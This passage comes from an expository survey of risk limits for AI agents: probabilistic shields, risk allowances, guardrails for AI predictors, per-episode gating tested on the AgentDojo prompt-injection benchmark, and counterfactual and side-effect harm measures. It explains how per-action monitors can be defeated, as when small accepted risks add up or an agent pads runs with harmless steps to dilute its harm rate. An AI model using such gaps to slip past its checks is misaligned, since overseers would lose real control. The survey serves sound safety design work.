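Most hazards in ASSE-Security are immediate, so this experiment doesn't explain the much better early warnings on *SafetyDrift*. A live test on 100 ASSE-Security tasks, 48 of them unsafe, has the same limit. The agent stayed safe on 35 of the 48 unsafe tasks with DreamGuard, 32 with the next best guard and 9 with no guard. It completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard.

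### False alarms at longer horizons

With a fixed limit on risk, a longer horizon can only add alarms, because the chance of harm within n steps never falls as n grows. The table shows how quickly this can happen, using Dhodapkar and Pishori's published probabilities of a violation within each horizon for all tasks combined.

| Horizon | From "safe" | From "mild" | From "elevated" or "critical" |
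|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 5 steps | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 10 steps | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a five-step forecast raises no alarms, while a ten-step forecast flags every run before the agent has done anything. With no time limit, every entry is 1, as it was for the boat on the stormy river. In the table, "mild" states are riskier than "critical" ones because the "mild" label covers different kinds of task and is especially common in communication runs, all of which end in violations.

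The limit therefore has to change with the horizon. Lin and colleagues take the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and choose a limit that only a target share of those scores exceed. This controls false alarms at any horizon, but only for runs similar to those used to set the limit. When they kept the same limits for the other three test sets, false alarms rose from 3.7 per cent to between 9.8 and 29.4 per cent.

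They tried only two- and three-step horizons for the built-up score, and chose three steps because it gave more early warnings without many more false alarms. Three steps is still less than half of an average *SafetyDrift* run, which has about eight steps.

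## Why individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one

Even if a guard recognises delayed harm, somebody has to decide how much risk it should allow. The usual limit applies to each action separately, so even a small one can permit a large total risk over many actions. In the exploding-bandit experiment, for example, an agent that takes a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 pulls survives them all with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, so its total risk is about 0.93.

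If an agent takes a known number of actions n with the same risk each time, it stays within a total risk limit T if the risk per action is at most 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n). For a total limit of 0.1 over 25 actions, this is about 0.0042 per action. Such a strict limit may block every useful action, and it leaves most of the total unused if only two or three of the 25 actions carry any risk.

### Two risks that each pass the test

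Judging each action over the long run doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent chooses twice in a row between a safe action and one with a 0.1 risk of harm. A last step then carries an unavoidable 0.1 risk. Suppose the risk limit for the whole run is 0.2.

| First choice | Second choice | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.1 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.19 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.19 |
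| Risky | Risky | 0.271 |

The first risky action has a least future harm of 0.19, because the safest continuation adds only the risk of the last step. If the agent survives, the second risky action also has a least future harm of 0.19. A shield that limits each action's least future harm to 0.2 allows both actions, and the total risk is 0.271. The relative limit that Jansen and colleagues use gives the same result with δ = 0.5, because it is also 0.2 at both choices. If there were 24 choices before the last step, both shields would allow all 24 risks, for a total risk of 0.93.

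Both scores are correct. The first assumes that the agent will act carefully later, and the second applies to an agent that has already survived the first risk, so it excludes that risk.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) allow an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps at or below a limit θ. They acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk an agent has already accumulated, a simplification that makes the computation tractable. If a perfectly safe continuation is always available, a rule like this permits a risk of θ at every step. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows any action within a fixed margin of the safest one.

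### When the limit is zero

A limit on each action controls the whole run if the limit is zero. A classical shield allows only actions with a least future harm of 0. Heck and colleagues credit Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with showing that this shield is safe and maximally permissive. Safe means that the whole run meets the limit whatever the agent proposes. Maximally permissive means that the shield never interferes with an agent whose policy already meets the limit.

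1. An agent that starts in the viability kernel and takes only allowed actions stays there, so it never reaches harm.
2. Every action that the shield blocks has a least future harm above 0. A policy with any chance of taking that action has a total harm above 0, whatever it does elsewhere, so it didn't meet the limit.

Both steps fail when the limit is above zero. Several positive risks can add up to more than the limit, and a policy that takes one risky action may still have an acceptable total risk.

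A relative limit can therefore be too loose or too strict. Suppose the limit on the run is 0.2 and δ is 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2, the shield also allows an action with a risk of 0.4, which breaks the limit immediately. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.1, even in a model where no policy could exceed 0.2.

### Why no shield can have both properties

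Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. The proof uses only one chance event and two choices. Suppose a river's current is equally likely to carry a boat to the left or right bank. At either bank, the pilot can moor or go over the falls. Let the limit be 0.5.

A pilot who would go over the falls only from the left bank has a total harm of 0.5, which is acceptable. The same is true of a pilot who would go over only from the right bank. A pilot who would go over from either bank has a total harm of 1.

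1. Suppose the boat arrives at the left bank and the pilot proposes the falls. A maximally permissive shield must allow this, because the pilot may be one who would have moored at the right bank.
2. For the same reason, it must allow the falls from the right bank.
3. The shield therefore never stops the pilot who would go over the falls from either bank, so it isn't safe.

Heck and colleagues add an earlier chance event to cover other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the boat could wreck immediately with probability 0.05, reach the fork with probability 0.1, and otherwise be safe. Going over the falls from one bank then brings the total risk to exactly 0.1, and going over from both banks brings it to 0.15.

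The total harm depends on what the pilot would do at both banks, but the shield observes only the bank where the boat arrives. A checker could add up the harm before the boat left if it had a copy of the pilot's complete policy, but a better model of the river wouldn't be enough. Shields are meant to work without that policy, and a pilot who is still learning doesn't have a fixed one.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

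A shield without access to the policy needs an assumption about the choices made on branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest choices, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous ones.

For each choice, the optimistic shield takes the harm that the choice makes unavoidable, L(s, a) − L(s), multiplies it by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to a running total. The agent's allowance is the limit minus the least harm possible from the start. If a proposed choice would take the total above the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions.

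In the example with two choices, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it, and the total harm stays at 0.19. But the shield fails at the fork in the river. The allowance is 0.5, and going over the falls uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at whichever bank the boat reaches. The shield allows it at both banks because it counts only the allowance used on the branch the boat is on.

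The pessimistic shield starts from the greatest future harm and credits the agent for choices that lower it. With two choices, the greatest harm is 0.271, so the agent needs a credit of 0.071 before it may take a risk. The shield therefore blocks the first risky action. The safe action that replaces it lowers the greatest harm to 0.19. This gives the agent a credit of 0.081, so the shield allows the second risky action. At the fork, the shield blocks the falls from both banks, although the limit would allow one.

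The optimistic shield is maximally permissive. It also has a weak form of safety, because the choices it has allowed so far always fit at least one acceptable policy. The pessimistic shield is safe and has a weak form of maximal permissiveness, because it blocks a choice only if the choices so far also fit an unacceptable policy.

The weak forms may be of little use over a long run with many chance events. Both running totals weight each choice by the probability of the path that led to it, and this probability shrinks with every chance event. An agent on an unlikely path therefore uses hardly any of its optimistic allowance and gains hardly any pessimistic credit. If the river had ten equally likely banks and the limit were 0.1, the optimistic shield would allow the falls from all ten.

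### Choosing which risks to allow

A designer can avoid guessing about the other branches by deciding in advance where the agent may take risks. At the fork, a shield is safe if it allows the falls from only one bank, either the left or the right. If the shield has access to the probabilities with which the pilot chooses, it can also divide the allowed risk between the banks, for example by letting the pilot take the falls with probability at most 0.3 on the left and at most 0.7 on the right.

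Heck and colleagues call a safe shield "saturated" if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof doesn't show how to build one. A model usually has many saturated shields, each allowing some policies that another blocks, and the theory provides no criterion for choosing the best.

One approximation starts with the classical shield and goes through a list of situations in which an agent proposed an action. It permits each proposal if the most dangerous policy then allowed would still meet the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early may leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

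The list can come from a log or from the agent's current work. If it comes from current work, the shield may change only between runs. A shield that changed during a run would permit the falls at whichever bank the boat had reached, and the total harm would again be 1.

They tested the shields on four simulated tasks with three types of agent and three limits. The table shows two cases with an agent that pursues reward and disregards safety. In one, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and other drones. In the other, a device with a limited battery serves requests.

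| Shield | Drone harm (limit 0.2) | Drone actions allowed | Battery harm (limit 0.05) | Battery actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 16% | 0 | 77% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action | 0.139 | 92% | 0.479 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.586 | 97% | 0.161 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 16% | 0 | 77% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 74% | 0.050 | 85% |
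| Built during operation | 0.197 | 73% | 0.047 | 84% |

Of the shields that met the limit on the drone task, the fixed-margin shield allowed the most actions, but it had no effect on the battery task. Without a guarantee, a designer would have to find out by trial whether it works on a given task.

The figures for the optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built during operation come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while the other figures come from exact calculations. This difference probably explains why the optimistic shield appears to reduce harm on the battery task without blocking anything. The pessimistic shield and the shield built during operation are proven safe, so the evidence for their safety doesn't depend on the simulations.

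On the drone task, a shield built from a log but without access to the agent's history allowed only 16 per cent of actions, compared with 74 per cent for the version with history. On the battery task, the two did about equally well. All these shields require a complete model of the task. The ones built from logs used a million recorded steps, although most came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000.

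### Carrying the remaining allowance forward

Another solution is to make the agent itself divide up the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to each state that records how much risk the agent may still take. At the start, this allowance equals the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it must also declare an allowance for every state that could come next, under two conditions:

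- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the present allowance.
- No state has an allowance below its least future harm. A harmful state therefore always has an allowance of 1.

Under these conditions, the allowance never rises on average, so its average after any number of steps is at most the starting limit. That average counts each run that has ended in harm as 1, so the probability of harm can't exceed the limit either.

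In the example with two choices, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.2. If it takes the first risk, harm has a probability of 0.1 and an allowance of 1. That leaves an allowance of (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.11, for the case where the agent survives. The second risky action needs an allowance of 0.19, so the agent may take it only about one time in eight. If the agent chooses the safe action first, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second risk.

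The allowance also deals with the autopilot that runs for one minute at a time. A shield with a limit of 0.1 allowed this autopilot to run, although the whole trip had a risk of 0.19. A pilot with an allowance of 0.1 can go past the first rock, but this uses up the allowance, so the pilot must stop before the second.

At the fork, the pilot has to divide an allowance of 0.5 before the current takes the boat. If the pilot declares 1 for the left bank and 0 for the right, the boat may go over the falls only from the left. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the pilot now has to reveal something about the branch that the shield never observes. The agent's problem becomes harder, because it must plan its risks as well as its actions.

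Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the least future harms are known exactly, the best policy under these conditions earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind that meets the limit. In practice these harms are estimated, and the estimates must never be too low, because an underestimate could let the agent commit to less future harm than it can achieve.

They tested the method in six simulated environments, with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. Their agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. It also earned more reward than two established methods that penalise or constrain average harm. Learning was usually a little slower than without a shield, and much slower in two environments where the shortest route ran beside lava and the agent had to find a bridge or a detour. As with most shields, the designer must know in advance how actions affect safety.

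### One answer and a whole deployment

The same gap appears in proposals for controlling AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event H by α or more. They set another threshold, A, for the whole period in which a system gives answers, and define the rise over that period as follows:

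Rise from the deployment = log-odds of H if the guardrail decides on every answer − log-odds of H if the system withholds every answer

A negative difference counts as zero. The system itself estimates the rise from each answer, but the rise from the deployment is calculated from the probabilities of an ideal predictor, which draws exactly the right conclusions from the training data. Bengio and colleagues call a trained predictor dangerous if the rise from its deployment exceeds A.

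Meeting the first threshold every time doesn't guarantee meeting the second, because many acceptable answers can combine into a larger effect. Suppose H has a probability of 0.001 if the system never answers, α is 0.1, and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.09. One answer raises the probability to only about 0.0011. If these increases add up, 100 answers raise the log-odds by 9 and the probability to about 0.89.

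The safety argument therefore needs the extra assumption that the rise from the deployment would stay within A if the ideal predictor ran the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say a designer must check or assume this separately for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system.

Much depends on this assumption. The paper's main argument is that a dangerous predictor must make many coordinated mistakes, and that such predictors are rare. In one example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 healthy users through gradual influence, with 100 safety-critical turns for each user. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

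But if each turn actually raises the log-odds by slightly less than α, the guardrail correctly allows every turn and the users still come to harm. Only the extra assumption rules out this case.

For a deployment with a fixed number of answers, a designer could divide the total allowed rise in log-odds, A, among them or keep a running budget. With A = 1 and 100 answers, each could raise the log-odds by 0.01. This works only if the designer can show how individual rises combine. Two halves of a dangerous formula may each be harmless alone, so the guardrail must see the first half when it judges the second. The paper's definition allows the guardrail to take past queries into account but doesn't require it, and the paper leaves the design of such budgets to later work.

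### Harmless steps that dilute the rate

Averaging harm over an agent's actions also hides the risk of a run. *G-CARB*, by Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. If a monitor divides the number of harmful events by the number of actions, one leak in a run of 20 actions gives a rate of 0.05. That would meet a limit of 0.05 even if every run ended in a leak.

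Yu and colleagues prove that for any limit α and any probability p between α and 1, there are runs in which the rate of harm per step never exceeds α but harm occurs with probability p. Their proof uses runs of K actions, where K is at least 1/α and only the last action can cause harm, with probability p. The rate is then 1/K, which is at most α, in a harmful run and 0 in any other. An agent could also lower its rate by adding pointless but harmless steps.

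Their alternative limits the probability of harm in a whole run, or episode. A scoring program rates each proposed action, and a gate ends the episode before the first action with a score above a threshold. To set the threshold, they replay n recorded episodes and count those in which harm occurs before the gate would have stopped the agent. They choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ α

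If every ordering of the recorded episodes and a new one is equally likely, the new episode's probability of harm is at most α on average. Harm counts even if the agent later repairs it.

They compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the text it reads contains malicious instructions. They took 984 recorded episodes from each of two language models and randomly split them in half 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

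| Model | Limit | Rate per step with a step-rate gate | Harmful episodes with a step-rate gate | Harmful episodes with no gate | Harmful episodes with G-CARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.05 | 0.027 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.10 | 0.027 | 13.3% | 13.3% | Under 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.034 | 15.4% | 22.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.044 | 22.5% | 22.5% | Under 10% |

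The step-rate gate met its limit every time, yet in three of the four cases it prevented no measurable harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two measures, because the step-rate gate received only the proposed action, while G-CARB also received selected parts of the history. Safety also required stopping many episodes. At a limit of 0.05, G-CARB stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 episodes and nearly all of the Qwen3 ones.

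A second part of the proposition describes another problem for a gate that has no access to the past. When a note is sent, the gate may be unable to distinguish a private note from a public one. If a fraction p of sends are leaks and the gate can't distinguish them from harmless sends, it must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones to keep harm within α. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, it must block at least three quarters of them.

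Yu and colleagues built 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs to test this. Every gate stopped all the leaks. A gate given only the current action also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, and one given the entire history stopped a third. G-CARB, which selects the earlier steps that connect private data to the proposed action, stopped none of the harmless runs. On AgentDojo, though, randomly selecting the same number of earlier steps worked about as well, so choosing the right steps has shown an advantage only in artificial cases.

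Limiting harm per episode also does not limit the number of episodes. If each episode has an independent 0.05 probability of harm, an agent that runs 25 of them has a 0.72 probability of causing harm at least once. To limit this probability, a designer has to set a total risk for a longer period, such as a year or the life of the system, and divide it among all the episodes in that period.

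## Separating harm an action causes from harm that was coming anyway

Once the boat is in the fast channel, a check with any limit below 1 blocks every action, so it gives the pilot no guidance. The same problem arises whenever the danger comes from outside. If a storm will sink the boat with probability 0.5 whatever the pilot does, a limit of 0.1 blocks even handing out life jackets.

One solution is to compare the action with a default policy, which is a fixed course of action such as braking or doing nothing. The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

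Extra harm of an action = probability of harm after the action − probability of harm under the default policy

In the fast channel, this difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for every action, so the check blocks nothing and the pilot can choose on other grounds. Unlike the comparison with the safest action, this method doesn't require knowing which action is safest. However, it subtracts one average from another, which can hide harm.

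### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The subtraction gives the same result for both, because 80 per cent of patients survive under either treatment. But treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

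| Treatment | Saved by it | Killed by it | Die either way | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Counterfactual harm counts only the people whom the action makes worse off:

Counterfactual harm of a = Σ Pr(a leads to y, and the default would have led to y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every pair of outcomes y and y*, and U(y) measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Because of the maximum, only losses count. For a yes-or-no harm event, the formula reduces to the probability that harm occurs after the action and would not have occurred under the default. With no treatment as the default, this probability is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

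Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way as harm, but with gains instead of losses, and prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in average utility. An agent that maximises average utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, because the extra 0.1 of patients that treatment 2 saves cancels out the 0.1 it kills. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent should avoid causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

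They applied the idea to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A slightly lower dose cut the expected harm, measured against taking no drug, by 90 per cent, while reducing the average effect by only 2 per cent.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, in which each outcome is a fixed function of the action and of "noise", meaning everything else that affects the outcome. To find out what would have happened, we keep the noise the same and change the action. A clinical trial alone isn't enough to build such a model. Survival rates of 0.8 with treatment 2 and 0.5 without it are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2. The harm is 0 if everyone who died with the treatment would have died without it, and 0.2 if they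 would all have lived.

Adding a penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would not be a reliable fix, though it might seem simpler. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make the objective favour an action that is more harmful than another and has no higher average utility.

### A camp that was about to be attacked

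Counterfactual harm can also be 0 when an action seems plainly harmful. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps. One camp holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. If it had done nothing, the rebels would have killed them, so the counterfactual harm relative to doing nothing is 0.

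Beckers and colleagues define harm through causation instead. On their account, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for that person than a default level of utility, which whoever applies the definition has to choose.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under their test, an action causes an outcome if a different action would have changed it, and we can hold some facts fixed as they actually turned out when we make the comparison. In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is being alive, it harmed them.

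A stricter form of the definition also requires that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. In another example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more seriously. Bob replies that he could have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. If he is right and an alert counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

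Richens and colleagues handle cases like the drone with a "path-specific" version of their measure, which leaves out effects that pass through chosen variables, such as the rebels' decision to attack. Beckers and colleagues object that nothing determines which paths to leave out, so a modeller can change the answer by choosing different paths. Richens and colleagues reply that we need this freedom. They compare a thief whose theft of $1 prevents another thief from stealing $2 with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say the thief harmed the victim and the shooter didn't.

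They also give a counterexample to the causal account. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the causal account implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though no choice by the officer could have saved him.

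The total counterfactual measure is the more natural choice for a check meant to prevent deaths, because it depends on whether the action changes the outcome. Its drawback is that it lets an agent kill anyone whom somebody else is certain to kill. In practice that certainty is doubtful, and if the rebels had a 0.9 chance of carrying out their attack, the counterfactual harm of the bombing would be 0.1 instead of 0.

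### Comparing whole futures

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) extends counterfactual harm from single choices, like those of the drone and the doctor, to sequences of choices. The paper starts from a problem with a common training method, which raises the penalty for breaking a safety rule until the learner stops breaking it. If some violations are unavoidable, for example because a vehicle starts too close to a wall, the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Designers can avoid this by starting every training run in a safe state, but then the learner rarely practises near the edge of the viability kernel.

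Vaskov and colleagues penalise only the violations that the learner causes or makes worse. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is

Harm(s) = E[ ( max γ^k g(s_k) − ( E[ max γ^k g(s̃_k) ] )₊ )₊ ]

- g(s) measures how badly a state breaks the safety rule. It is positive for a violation and zero or negative for a safe state.
- s_k is the state k steps after s when the agent follows its own policy. The maximum runs over all later steps, so it picks out the worst violation still to come. The factor γ^k discounts distant violations.
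- s̃_k is the state k steps after s in a simulation where the default policy takes over at s. The simulation uses the same chance events that the agent met, such as the same patch of ice, or infers them from the record if it can't observe them.
-₊ keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0.
- E takes an average over chance events. The inner E covers whatever remains uncertain about the simulated default, and the outer E covers everything that could happen to the agent.

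Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and the default policy is to brake as hard as possible. Let g be the speed of impact, or the negative of the distance to spare if the car stops in time, and ignore discounting.

| Distance | What the driver does | Driver's worst g | Default's worst g | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Waits 0.2 seconds, then brakes | −1 | −5 | 0 |
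| 30 m | Waits one second, then brakes | 15.5 | −5 | 15.5 |
| 10 m | Brakes at once | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 10 m | Never brakes | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

Without the inner ₊, the driver in the first row would be assigned a harm of 4 for stopping with less room to spare. In the third row, the car crashes, but the driver did nothing to make the crash worse. In the fourth, the crash was unavoidable, and the driver is responsible only for the extra speed. The outer ₊ stops a run in which the agent does better than the default from offsetting one in which it does worse, as the maximum does in the treatment example.

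Richens and colleagues compare the outcomes of a single action, while Vaskov and colleagues compare outcomes over an unlimited horizon because an agent may take several steps to leave the viability kernel. Suppose the driver at 30 m chooses every tenth of a second whether to brake, and never does. After two choices the car could still stop. The third makes a crash unavoidable, but the crash happens 1.2 seconds later. If each comparison covered only a tenth of a second, there would be no collision under either policy until the very end, when braking would barely reduce the speed of impact.

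The unlimited comparison gives a harm of 20 at the start, because the driver will hit the obstacle at 20 m/s and the default would stop in time. The harm, and therefore the penalty, stays at this maximum while braking could still prevent the crash, then falls to 11.1 at 20 m and 4.5 at 10 m.

The program can't simulate forever, so it runs the default for four or five steps and then uses a learned estimate of the worst violation that would follow. The horizon is unlimited only to the extent that this estimate is accurate.

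### The rover and the truck

Vaskov and colleagues tested the measure on two simulated tasks. In one, a rover drives round a U-shaped corridor where the exact slipperiness of the ground is unknown. Its default policy is to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the centre. In the other, a truck parks a trailer, and its default policy is to brake as hard as possible without turning the wheels any further. Following the default policy would have broken the safety rule from half of the rover's starting states and 22 per cent of the truck's.

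The table shows five of the ten training methods compared from 20,000 starting states. "Safe share" is the share of starts that were safe under the default policy and also safe under the learned one.

| Training limit | Rover: safe share | Rover: chance of harm | Truck: safe share | Truck: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation, training from safe starts only | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
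| Average violation compared with the default, over all starts together | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Average violation compared with the default, in each state | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Size of counterfactual harm | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

The limit in the second row is an average, so an agent can crash from good starts and still meet it if it does better than the default from bad ones. The truck crashed from a fifth of the starts that the default handled safely.

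Limiting counterfactual harm gave the lowest chance of harm on both tasks, but the version that did so differed between them. Vaskov and colleagues explain that a truck heading for a collision has to brake at exactly the maximum rate to cause no harm at all, and a policy with some randomness rarely does. Unlike a limit on the size of the harm, a limit on its probability treats braking slightly below the maximum as a complete failure.

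The chance of harm favours these two methods because it is close to what they were trained on. On the safe share, their advantage is small for the rover and disappears for the truck. The truck's total violations are better evidence because they don't depend on a comparison with the default. The version that limits the size of harm had the fewest and least severe violations. The extra simulation added 5 per cent to training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the truck.

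### Harm scored one step at a time

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies counterfactual harm to sequences of decisions by comparing actions within each time step. Its harm rate is the share of people for whom the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action. The learner maximises the total outcome minus β times the harm rate at each step.

In the paper's small example, four patients each receive two treatments, either surgery or medication each time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces the harm rate to a quarter of cases.

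The researchers also applied the method to 8,916 synthetic records of HIV patients, each covering 60 months. A learner that ignored harm reached an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. With β = 7, the outcome fell to 5.10 and the harm rate to 0.065. These rates depend on an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, which cannot be determined from data. With β = 7, the harm rate stayed between 0.065 and 0.077 for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

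This definition misses harm that an action causes by changing the next state. Suppose the pilot drifts into the fast channel (C), and the reference action is to stay at the pier. In the first minute the boat is unharmed either way, so the harm is 0. In the next minute it goes over the falls, but the reference action would not have saved it once it was in the fast channel, so the harm is again 0. The definition therefore counts no harm at either step, even though drifting into the channel wrecked the boat.

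The wreck still lowers the total outcome, so the learner has some incentive to avoid it. But that total is an average, and the harm term was meant to protect individuals whose harm is hidden in averages. A drug that suppresses the virus this month but leaves it resistant to later drugs could badly harm some patients without raising the harm rate.

### Resetting the default

Researchers who study side effects have examined the same problem in detail. A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the agent's task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent when it makes other states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. They compare three baselines.

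- The starting state. This can lead an agent to prevent changes that are none of its business. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent takes the dish away because eating it is irreversible.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Here the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this "overcompensation".
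- The state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. This baseline resets at every step, so once the vase is off the belt, the agent has nothing to gain by putting it back.

Resetting the baseline at every step hides delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is still intact. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already falling, so the vase breaks in the baseline too. The outcome matches the baseline at every step, and the agent receives no penalty.

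The 2018 paper's remedy is to simulate inaction forward from the moment of the action. One simulation starts from the state after the action and the other from the state after doing nothing instead, and the agent does nothing further in either. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the agent pays the penalty when it lets go. For a harm event, the same idea gives

Charge for a in s = Pr(harm if the agent takes a and then does nothing) − Pr(harm if the agent does nothing from s onwards)

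with a negative result counted as 0. If a boat left alone stays safely at the pier, drifting into the fast channel (C) has a charge of 1 − 0 = 1. Every later action in the channel has a charge of 0, so the pilot pays for the wreck once, at the decision that made it unavoidable.

An earlier version by other researchers compared the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, giving less weight to distant ones. In small grid worlds, agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and didn't put the vase back. The experiments didn't include a version without the forward simulation, so the support for including it comes from examples like the falling vase.

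### What forward simulation gets wrong

Simulating inaction after an action misjudges the harm of actions that need a follow-up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. If the simulated agent does nothing after take-off, it lands badly, so the real agent is penalized for an injury it would have avoided. The paper suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead.

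The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a different failure. An agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Forward simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door and prevent the damage.

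We could fix this by letting the penalty go below 0, so that closing the door would cancel the earlier penalty. But then an agent could also be rewarded for stopping events it had no part in, which brings back the problem with the sushi.

The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the task without resetting it. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The agent may again undo its own good work, as it did with the vase on the belt. The designer can prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is off the belt, rather than once for the rescue.

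The formula from *Do No Harm* handles the door without this change because it compares the default with everything the agent goes on to do. Measured from inside the house, opening the door and closing it again causes no harm, while leaving it open does. However, the score for opening the door depends on the agent's later choices, so scoring it correctly requires an accurate forecast of those choices.

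All these comparisons involve the same trade-off as simulation in a learned model. They have to run long enough to show delayed effects, as *Low impact agency* (2023) points out, but errors build up as they run. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that nobody can compute such simulations properly in realistic settings. They consider the problem worse for a baseline that runs from the start, because it has longer to diverge from the real world. The objection is strong for slow or chaotic processes but weaker for a falling vase, which needs only a few seconds of simulated time.

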